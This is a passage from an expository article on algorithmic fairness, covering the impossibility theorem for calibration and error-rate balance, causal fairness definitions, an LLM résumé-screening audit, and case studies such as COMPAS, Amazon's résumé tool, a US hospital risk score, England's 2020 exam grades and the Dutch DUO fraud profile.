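The balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. For example, among defendants who will not reoffend, Black defendants must not have a higher average score than white defendants. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

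The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in every group. If calibration holds, the average score across a whole group equals its base rate *p*, because the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Hence

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*).

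For group A above, with a base rate of 50%, this means that *x* = 1 − *y*. For group B, with a base rate of 25%, *x* = (1 − *y*)/3. Both equations can hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Prediction is then perfect, since everyone without the outcome scores 0% and everyone with it scores 100%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, although such a score can't tell people apart.

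The proof applies to any method of scoring, whether a judge or a computer makes the estimates. Giving the model access to race would not remove the conflict between the metrics.

The identity for flags also allows equal error rates in both groups if a flag is never wrong. Such a flag has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses 40% of the reoffenders in each. Strict calibration rules this case out, because the absence of a flag would mean a 29% risk in group A (240 reoffenders among 840 unflagged people) and a 12% risk in group B (120 among 1,020).

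### Settling for approximate fairness

Few people would call a score unfair because its false positive rates were 21% and 22%. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore allowed each metric to differ a little between groups. They used a computer to list the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value for different pairs of base rates, in steps of one percentage point. When they required the metrics to be equal, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When they allowed differences of up to ten points, they found 199,314. With a limit of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

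This does not contradict the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the fairness conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But that version describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, so it does not imply that a five-point tolerance is useless when base rates differ by 12 points, as they do in the Broward data.

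Even so, an arithmetically possible combination can be a poor one. With the Broward base rates and predictive values of 63% for Black defendants and 58% for white defendants, close to those of COMPAS, false negative rates of 55% and 50% give false positive rates of 28% and 23.5%. Each of the three metrics then differs by no more than five points between the groups. But the score would miss 55% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% for COMPAS, and both of its error rates would be higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. A more accurate score would make it easier to balance the metrics because it would produce fewer errors.

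Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, including school tests from Ukraine and loans from Taiwan, for selections of people that met the constraints without losing predictive value. Their search could use the actual outcomes, which a model in use would have to predict, so it can show that a fair selection exists but not that anyone could have found it in advance. Bell and colleagues report better evidence on that point from Rodolfa and co-workers, who equalised false negative rates in four public policy problems without reducing predictive value. Those projects had few places to give out, and a short list of the most likely cases tends to have a high predictive value, which makes the constraints easier to meet.

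Employers who interview a few applicants may be in a similar position. Comparing more groups makes the problem harder, because base rates can differ more between, say, Black women and white men than between Black and white people overall.

### What a gap in error rates can show

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, go further and doubt that error rates are the right thing to equalise at all. Suppose a judge knows everyone's exact risk and detains anyone above 50%. Group A has 100 people with a 60% risk and 100 with a 20% risk. Group B has 20 people with a 60% risk and 180 with a 20% risk. If everyone's outcome could be known, the judge's false positive rates would be:

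- Group A: 40 of the 120 people who would not reoffend, or 33%
- Group B: 8 of the 152 people who would not reoffend, or 5%

The judge has treated people with the same risk identically, and the rates differ only because more people in group A are above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, because an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, while any unfairness would lie in where the threshold is set.

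To lower group A's rate to 5%, the judge would have to release 84 people with a 60% risk, about 50 of whom would reoffend. To raise group B's rate to 33%, she would have to detain about 53 people with a 20% risk. Group A's rate would also drop from 33% to 20% if police arrested another 100 low-risk people from the group and the judge released them all, though this would help no one.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward data to estimate the size of the trade-off in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. They estimated that equalising false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7%, compared with a rule that detains the same number of people but uses one risk threshold for everyone. About 14% of the people detained under equalised rates would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. The weaknesses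 of the arrest records affect the size of these estimates but not the direction of the effect, because the single threshold already gives the lowest estimated violent crime for that number of detentions and an added constraint cannot lower it.

The objection is limited because its imaginary judge knows everyone's exact risk, and COMPAS does not come close to that. With a real score, false positive rates may differ because the groups' risks differ or because the score is less accurate for one group, and the rates alone do not show which explanation is right. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but so are equal rates, because two faults can cancel each other out.

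Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. Accurate estimates can require using a protected attribute. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In the Broward data, ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating. The score was therefore unfair to women by the standard Northpointe used to defend it on race. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

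Calibration has a serious weakness of its own, because a score can be right on average about a group while leaving out facts that would separate its members. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose 20% of borrowers in a mostly Black neighbourhood default, but half have steady incomes and a 5% risk, while the other half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at the address gives everyone there a score of 20% and turns them all away. If Black and white residents default at the same rate, the score is perfectly calibrated, even though the bank has refused many reliable borrowers it could have identified by their incomes.

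### Arrests as a measure of crime

All these calculations depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate, but the COMPAS data record arrests, and police do not solve most crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the error in the base rates differs by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest white and Black offenders at different rates for the same offence, especially for low-level crimes such as minor drug use.

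People sometimes raise this point in defence of ProPublica's conclusion, but it damages Northpointe's reply at least as much. In the example of two groups of 1,200, if police catch every reoffender in group A but only five in six in group B, whether or not they were flagged, then the 300 recorded reoffenders in group B are really 360, and the 180 correct flags are really 216 out of 240. The recorded predictive value is still 75% in both groups, but the true value is 75% in group A and 90% in group B. Members of group A are being flagged on weaker grounds, and a test of predictive parity would not detect this. Group B's true false positive rate is also lower than recorded, at 24 of 840, or 2.9%, instead of 6.7%.

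One response is to predict an outcome that police record more evenly. Many researchers believe that arrests for violent crime are less distorted than arrests for minor offences. ProPublica tested COMPAS's separate violence score and still found a disparity, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. The positive predictive values were only 21% and 17%, so about four in five flags for violence were wrong. Skewed arrests for minor offences therefore cannot fully explain the gap in error rates, although the data contain the same cut-off mistake that Barenstein found.

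Other researchers conclude that nobody should use the COMPAS data to test general methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises objections by Bao and colleagues, including biased outcome labels, unreliable records of race and the lack of dependable ground truth for correcting them, but still uses the data for a technical comparison with earlier work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, says COMPAS drew attention to the subject but has serious limits as a benchmark. The identity and the theorem hold for any set of outcomes, but these objections make it uncertain how much the true base rates differ in Broward, and therefore how much of the conflict between metrics was unavoidable there.

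### Whether fairness requires any of these metrics

Fairness may not require a score to satisfy every metric. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness could require. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it exceeds 50%. Hedden considers this algorithm plainly fair because nobody could make a better prediction and it ignores which room a person is in.

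Now give each room 100 people. In room A, 60 coins have an 80% chance of heads and 40 have a 5% chance. In room B, 50 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Each room should produce 50 heads, so the base rates are equal. The expected results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of heads | 60 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

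The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It is still calibrated, because coins with a score of 60% land heads 60% of the time in every room. If the algorithm is fair, none of the violated criteria can be necessary for fairness. The equal base rates make this argument stronger than the impossibility theorem. The theorem shows only that the criteria conflict when base rates differ, so each could still be a requirement of fairness, with some unfairness unavoidable. Hedden denies that the violated criteria are requirements at all. He does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and the redlining example shows why it could not be.

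The most direct reply is *People Are Not Coins* (2022), by Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two colleagues. They point out that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a person's risk score comes from what other, similar people did. A 20-year-old with one previous arrest gets a high score because many other 20-year-olds with the same record reoffended. They consider this difference morally important. A fairness criterion may be necessary when a prediction rests on the behaviour of a group, even if it is unnecessary when the prediction rests only on facts about the individual.

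The reply limits Hedden's conclusion, since nearly every system that courts, banks and employers use makes predictions of the second kind. It does not establish that such systems must have equal error rates, and the example of the judge who knows everyone's exact risk still counts against a general rule requiring them. But it does show that a prediction can harm people because the available data describe them crudely. If a score separates careful from careless members of one group well but lumps those of another together, the careful members of the second group will get more false flags than they would with better information. Comparing error rates sometimes reveals this problem, while checking calibration does not.

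## Tests that ask whether a proxy caused the decision

The metrics in the COMPAS dispute compare rates between groups, and rates alone cannot show the reason for a system's decisions. Suppose everyone from school X lives north of a river and everyone from school Y lives south of it. One employer selects applicants by school and another selects by address. They pick the same people, so their selection rates and error rates match. But if school X teaches the job better and address has nothing to do with the work, only the employer who selects by school has a defence.

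Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proved that no criterion calculated from records of decisions can always determine whether group membership affects a score by an illegitimate route. This holds even if the records contain everyone's group, features, score and true outcome, and someone has already decided which features are legitimate. The proof describes two situations that produce identical data. In one, the best score is a legitimate qualification that group membership affects, while in the other it is the sum of group membership and a different variable. Distinguishing such situations requires information from outside the data, either about which people are alike or about what causes what.

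### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals. Their standard, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two people *x* and *y*,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, *M*(*x*) is the system's probability of each decision for person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can be the difference in the probability of a yes. If *d* is 0.1 for two applicants and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

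The system therefore has to make some decisions at random. A fixed pass mark breaks the rule because someone just below it has no chance of passing, while someone just above it is certain to pass. Giving everyone the same chance satisfies the rule but is useless for choosing people, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful system that satisfies it.

Individual fairness prevents some abuses that equal selection rates allow. An employer could meet demographic parity by interviewing the strongest candidates from group A and weak ones from group B, perhaps to make group B look less able. Individual fairness forbids this because strong candidates from group B would be treated worse than similar candidates from group A. But it guarantees roughly equal selection rates only if the two groups are similar overall, as measured by *d*.

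Whether a model passes then depends on the choice of *d*. In the two-school example, the model approved 60% of applicants from X and 30% of those from Y. If *d* ignores school, the model violates the rule whenever applicants from X and Y are otherwise alike. If *d* places the two schools 0.3 apart, the same model passes. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose one publicly, subject to revision. It could include a deliberate adjustment, like the extra points that some colleges add to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Fifteen years later, *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) still lists as a difficulty that people have to define similarity for each context and can bring their own biases to it.

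### One graph and three definitions

The other approach is to state what causes what. A causal graph does this with arrows, each standing for a direct effect. Take a hiring model with the following graph:

- Race affects neighbourhood and school.
- School affects skill.
- Neighbourhood, school and skill each affect the decision.

Race can then reach the decision through neighbourhood, through school alone, or through school and then skill.

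Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let *G* be the person's group, *X* the other recorded facts and *Ŷ* the prediction, and let [*G* ← *g*′] mean that the group is changed to *g*′. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible result *y* and every other group *g*′,

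P(*Ŷ*[*G* ← *g*] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Ŷ*[*G* ← *g*′] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

Whatever the group affects changes with it, and only background factors stay fixed. Suppose that, because of unequal schools, a skill test gives 60 + *U* points to people in group A and 50 + *U* to people in group B, where *U* is a personal component unrelated to group. An applicant from group B scores 58. The calculation has three steps:

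1. Infer her background component from her score: *U* = 8.
2. Change her group to A.
3. Recalculate her score: 68.

A model that ranks people by raw score would have ranked her higher if she had been in group A, so it is unfair by this definition. Ranking people by *U* is fair, and places her above someone from group A who scored 65.

Ranking by *U* requires knowing each applicant's group. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example in which members of one race prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, while aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. In their simple version, adding race as an input lets the model remove the part of the preference that is unrelated to aggressive driving. An American employer who adjusted test scores in the same way would face legal risk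 under *Ricci*.

Kilbertus and colleagues offer two definitions that forbid less. The stricter one, unresolved discrimination, treats every causal path from race to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that race influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants in the 1970s. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjustment for department. Department choice is a resolving variable for anyone who accepts it as the applicant's own.

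The more permissive definition, proxy discrimination, accepts every path except those through a variable that someone has named as a proxy. A score *S* is free of it if

P(*S* | do(proxy = *p*)) = P(*S* | do(proxy = *p*′))

for all values *p* and *p*′. The word "do" means setting the proxy by intervention, as when a researcher prints a different name on a résumé, instead of comparing people who already have different names.

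The three definitions give different verdicts on the graph:

| Path from race to decision | Counterfactual fairness | Unresolved discrimination, skill resolves | Unresolved discrimination, school resolves | Proxy discrimination, neighbourhood is the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through neighbourhood | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Through school alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
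| Through school, then skill | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The middle two columns use the same definition, graph and data. Their results for school differ because skill is the only legitimate reason for a disparity in one column, while the other also allows the school itself. Evidence can inform that choice, for instance by showing whether people from X do better work than equally skilled people from Y. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court refused to accept a diploma requirement without such evidence. But someone who thinks nobody should lose a job because of segregated schooling could accept the evidence and still reject school as a legitimate reason.

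The results also depend on which arrows are in the causal diagram. If neighbourhood determines which school people attend, an arrow runs from neighbourhood to school, and the proxy definition now rules out all three paths, because the effect of neighbourhood includes its effect on school and skill. Deleting the address would no longer be enough, and the model would also have to subtract what the neighbourhood contributed to the other inputs. Deletion is enough when the proxy doesn't affect the other inputs. A first name seems to meet that condition, though years of missed callbacks could leave a person with a Black name with a thinner work history.

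Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assumed that race and sex affected college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year law school grades, so they did not use any recorded score directly. They instead estimated each student's underlying "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.929, or 0.918 in a version with stronger assumptions, compared with 0.894 for a model that only left out race and sex. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the fairness of the result depends on the assumed equations, and the researchers acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

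### Splitting a disparity between qualifications and proxies

An auditor can also measure how much of a disparity runs along each causal path, which is called a path-specific effect. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies this measure to résumé screening. Most earlier tests of language models put randomly chosen names on résumés. This removes the real-world link between race and qualifications, so those tests cannot measure the part of a disparity that runs through qualifications. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 artificial résumés that imitate the US workforce. They took sex, race, age, state and education from a 2023 census survey, and modelled years of experience on a long-running household study. The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

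Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit to a job description. Yu and colleagues counted education level and years of experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. For sex, the method estimates how the average score would change if women had men's qualifications but kept their own names and states. It also estimates the change if only the names and states switched. The results can depend on which switch comes first, so they average the results from both orders. The direct effect is the part of the gap between men's and women's average scores that neither the qualifications nor the proxies explain.

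Positive figures in these examples favour men or white applicants:

| Model, job and comparison | Total | Direct | Through qualifications | Through proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, accountants, race | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.22 | −1.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers, sex | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, schoolteachers, sex | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, software developers, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.75 |

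An auditor who looked only at totals would pass GPT-4o-mini in both rows. Among accountants, qualifications shifted its scores in favour of white applicants, while names and states shifted them towards other applicants, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Qualifications and proxies both had statistically detectable effects in 53 of the 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and attribute. The disparity came only through qualifications in six combinations and only through proxies in another six. Most of the effects were small on a 100-point scale. The largest came from adding a photograph, which raised one image-reading model's direct effect in favour of male construction labourers from 0.1 to 7.4 points.

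Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 combinations without photographs, and concluded that models infer sex or race from the rest of the résumé. But they wrote each résumé by fixed rules from the person's name, state, age, education and experience, so only those details could convey sex or race. The direct effects probably include information that the researchers discarded when they grouped names into a few types, states into four regions and education into three levels, so some of what they measured as direct may belong to the proxy path.

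The data also leave out two of the most important proxies, racially distinctive first names and the reputation of particular colleges. First names in the data depend only on sex and age, so a distinctively Black first name is equally common among Black and white applicants of the same sex and age, and only surnames signal race. The schools are fictional, so the results concern only a person's level of education. Counting education as a qualification is a choice, as Yu and colleagues say, and an auditor who counted it as a proxy would get a different split from the same scores.

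### Whether anyone can switch race and keep everything else

The causal approach has a legal counterpart in a US court's test for discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework these methods use, cites this test, and Phenomenal World (2019) quotes it.

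Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against testing for discrimination by changing a person's race and holding everything else fixed. An experimenter can change a name, but she argues that two people can be identical except for race only if race is no more than its outward signs, such as skin colour. She holds that slavery, segregation and immigration law created American racial categories and also shaped neighbourhoods and schools. Switching an applicant's race while holding neighbourhood, school and skill fixed would then remove much of what race consists of. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no causal comparison of this kind can identify discrimination. Identifying it, in her view, requires an account of the social meanings and practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

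Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a similar objection to counterfactual fairness. Developers must define race before they can switch it, and the definition that fits the method most easily is a biological one that Kasirzadeh and Smart consider outdated. They also describe the method as keeping a person's other features the same, which is not quite right, because Kusner and colleagues let everything that race affects change with it. In the skill test example, only the eight points of *U* stay fixed. The objection still applies, because the calculation assumes that the applicant's race did not affect those eight points, and we cannot confirm this from her test score.

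A common reply is that the experiment changes the decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* attributes this reply to Greiner and Rubin, and Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments with names on job applications in the same way. A correspondence audit changes a signal on paper. The reply is especially strong for software that takes the name as an input, like the program at St George's. If changing only the name changes the score, then the name affected the score, regardless of what race is.

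But on this reply, an audit does not measure the effect of race as such, and it is still unclear what the signal includes. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that perceiving someone's race often involves forming beliefs about other things, such as income or a criminal record. Suppose an employer rejects Lakisha because her name makes him think she is poor. A researcher who regards that belief as part of perceiving race will count the rejection as an effect of race, while one who regards it as a separate factor will try to remove it by giving her an address in a well-off area. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not oppose such experiments, but they want researchers to defend this choice openly because it depends on a view of what equal treatment requires. Keita and colleagues avoid the issue by describing their results as a response to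 a whole bundle of cues.

The reply also doesn't cover effects of race that came before the application. An audit changes only the name and holds the rest of the résumé fixed, so it cannot detect an effect of race that runs through neighbourhood or school. The two-school model doesn't use names, so an audit that swapped them would find no gap, although the model approves 54% of group A and 36% of group B.

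## Systems that learned unequal treatment from past records

Past records produced the disparities in Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, a risk score that American hospitals used, the model that graded English pupils in 2020, and the Dutch student finance agency's fraud checks. Those records shaped the inputs, the target variable or the decisions that developers used as examples. As far as anyone has reported, none of the four systems scored people by name, so swapping the names on applications would probably not have exposed the bias.

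### Amazon's résumé tool

Nearly everything public about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. They said a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the programs on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

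The word and the college names were proxies for sex, and past hiring is the most likely reason they counted against applicants. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Whether it does depends on what the tool predicts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past applicants had the word "women's" on their résumés, and the company hired 10% of them and 10% of everyone else. The data would give a model that predicts hiring no basis for penalising the word, however rare it was. The model would learn a penalty if the company had hired only 4% of the 50. A model that measures resemblance to a typical past résumé could penalise the word just for being rare. Amazon has not published the target variable,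 so nobody outside the company can tell whether the penalty came from past hiring decisions or from the word's rarity.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Poor performance may also have been a reason, since Dastin reports that the programs returned results almost at random.

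The evidence about Amazon's résumé tool is thin for such a famous case. Amazon released no code, data or test results, and the Reuters article gives no selection rates, so we can't calculate an impact ratio or even be sure that women got lower ratings on average. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. The story makes it credible that a résumé model can pick up proxies for sex, but we can't tell from it how many women, if any, were harmed.

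### A health score that predicted cost

The evidence on the hospital score is far better, because researchers had its inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health. US hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

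The score used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs and used cost as a proxy for illness.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured health needs equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

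Checking the scores against cost would not have revealed any of this, because patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The score was therefore fair by the standard that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' bias. If two patients have the same illnesses but one is likely to cost $10,000 and the other $8,200, an accurate cost model has to rank the first one higher, and making it more accurate does not help the second.

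People usually quote a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in Black patients' share of the top group as the effect of correcting the score. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which a hospital would have to predict, so the 46.5% figure is more useful for measuring the size of the disparity than for predicting how many Black patients a corrected score would select.

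In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race, and changed only the target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
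| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. This worked because the claims already contained plenty of information about illness, but the cost model had weighted each item by how much it added to the bill. The new model was better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, though it was worse at finding expensive ones.

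Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but their decisions changed the share of Black patients only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the company and the researchers tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a rollout beyond this test only as a hope.

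The number of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect target. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. The new target may still understate their needs, though probably by less than cost does.

### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. Pupils were to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the predictions to be generous and wanted results in line with earlier years, so it adopted a model it called the direct centre-level performance approach (a "centre" is a school or college). Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced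 extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the method.

For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the model treated a large class as follows:

1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted that distribution if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
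3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If earlier results were on record for every pupil, the share of the class that would get a particular grade was

*P* = *C* + *q* − *p*

where *C* is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade, *q* is the share that national data predict for this year's pupils from their earlier results, and *p* is the same prediction for the past pupils.

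In a class of 20 at a school where nobody had recently achieved an A*, the top grade, *q* and *p* cancel out if this year's pupils have the same earlier results as past ones, and the share of A* grades is zero. If the class is stronger, with a *q* of 5% and a *p* of 3%, the share is 2%, or 0.4 of a pupil, so even the best pupil will probably not get an A*. Her own earlier results make up only a twentieth of the class's adjustment, and her teacher's prediction is not used. The same arithmetic could fail the lowest-ranked pupil because someone at the school had failed before. A later step adjusted grade boundaries nationally but added no evidence about any individual's ability.

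The model treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. If a school had five or fewer entries in a subject, averaged over current and past years, pupils received the grades their teachers had given. If it had between five and 15, the model gave the teachers' grades partial weight. This was statistically sensible, but teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so it benefited pupils in small classes, which are more common at private schools. The share of A level grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives, and only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes tend to be large.

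When pupils received their A level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Many pupils lost university places, and there were protests. Scotland had abandoned its own moderated grades two days earlier. On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave way, and Ofqual's chair acknowledged that the process had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that each pupil then received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one. The share of A level grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from 25% in 2019.

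Ofqual's later analyses found no evidence that the calculated grades were systematically biased against pupils with protected characteristics or from poorer homes, even though a school carries information about its pupils' ethnicity and family income. Income is not a protected attribute in British law. The stronger complaint concerned individual pupils, because the model, like the bank that judged borrowers by their neighbourhood, could be about right for a school as a whole but badly wrong about its best pupil.

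*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades did not consistently favour either better-off or poorer pupils. The gap in grades between schools in the most deprived areas and those in better-off areas narrowed slightly compared with earlier years, but grades at private schools rose slightly more than elsewhere.

### The Dutch student finance agency

The Dutch agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180, with more points for vocational students, younger students and students registered close to their parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile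 as a simple set of rules that scored more than 350,000 students. Officials and municipal investigators, not a computer, had drawn up these rules during a pilot, using their own past experience.

Journalists exposed the problem in June 2023. They had asked lawyers about clients whom DUO accused of misusing the grant, and 367 of 376 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Lawyers' clients are not a random sample. Better figures came a year later in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), for which the national statistics office supplied the origins of whole groups of students. Of the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014, 22% had a non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

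- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be picked for a check
- 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong

Checks were rare, so the ratio of 6.2 reflects rates of about 3.2% and 0.5%.

Two of the three inputs, education level and distance from parents, worked against students with a non-European background. They made up 63% of students in the lowest levels of vocational education and 13% of those at research universities. They were 42% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents at a different address, and 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age worked in their favour, because they tended to be older and the profile gave younger students more points, but it did not offset the other two inputs.

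The profile accounts for only part of the disparity. Officials selected students from the list by hand, and among those with a high score they picked students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but did not investigate the cause. The working instructions may have contributed. For example, they ruled out visits to student houses and treated living with relatives as a reason to visit.

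By Algorithm Audit's counts, about 60% of checks on students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% for everyone else. This seems to favour DUO, since if those findings were reliable, checks on these students were more likely to uncover real misuse. Algorithm Audit declined to conclude that misuse was more common in this group because the profile and the officials had already chosen whom to visit, the random sample was too small to settle the question, and it could not test whether the visits themselves were fair. DUO's internal investigation also found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify using it. Such records are dangerous to learn from because students with a non-European background made up 86% of the 1,240 recorded cases of misuse in the 2014 group, and a model trained on those cases would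 have directed even more checks at them.

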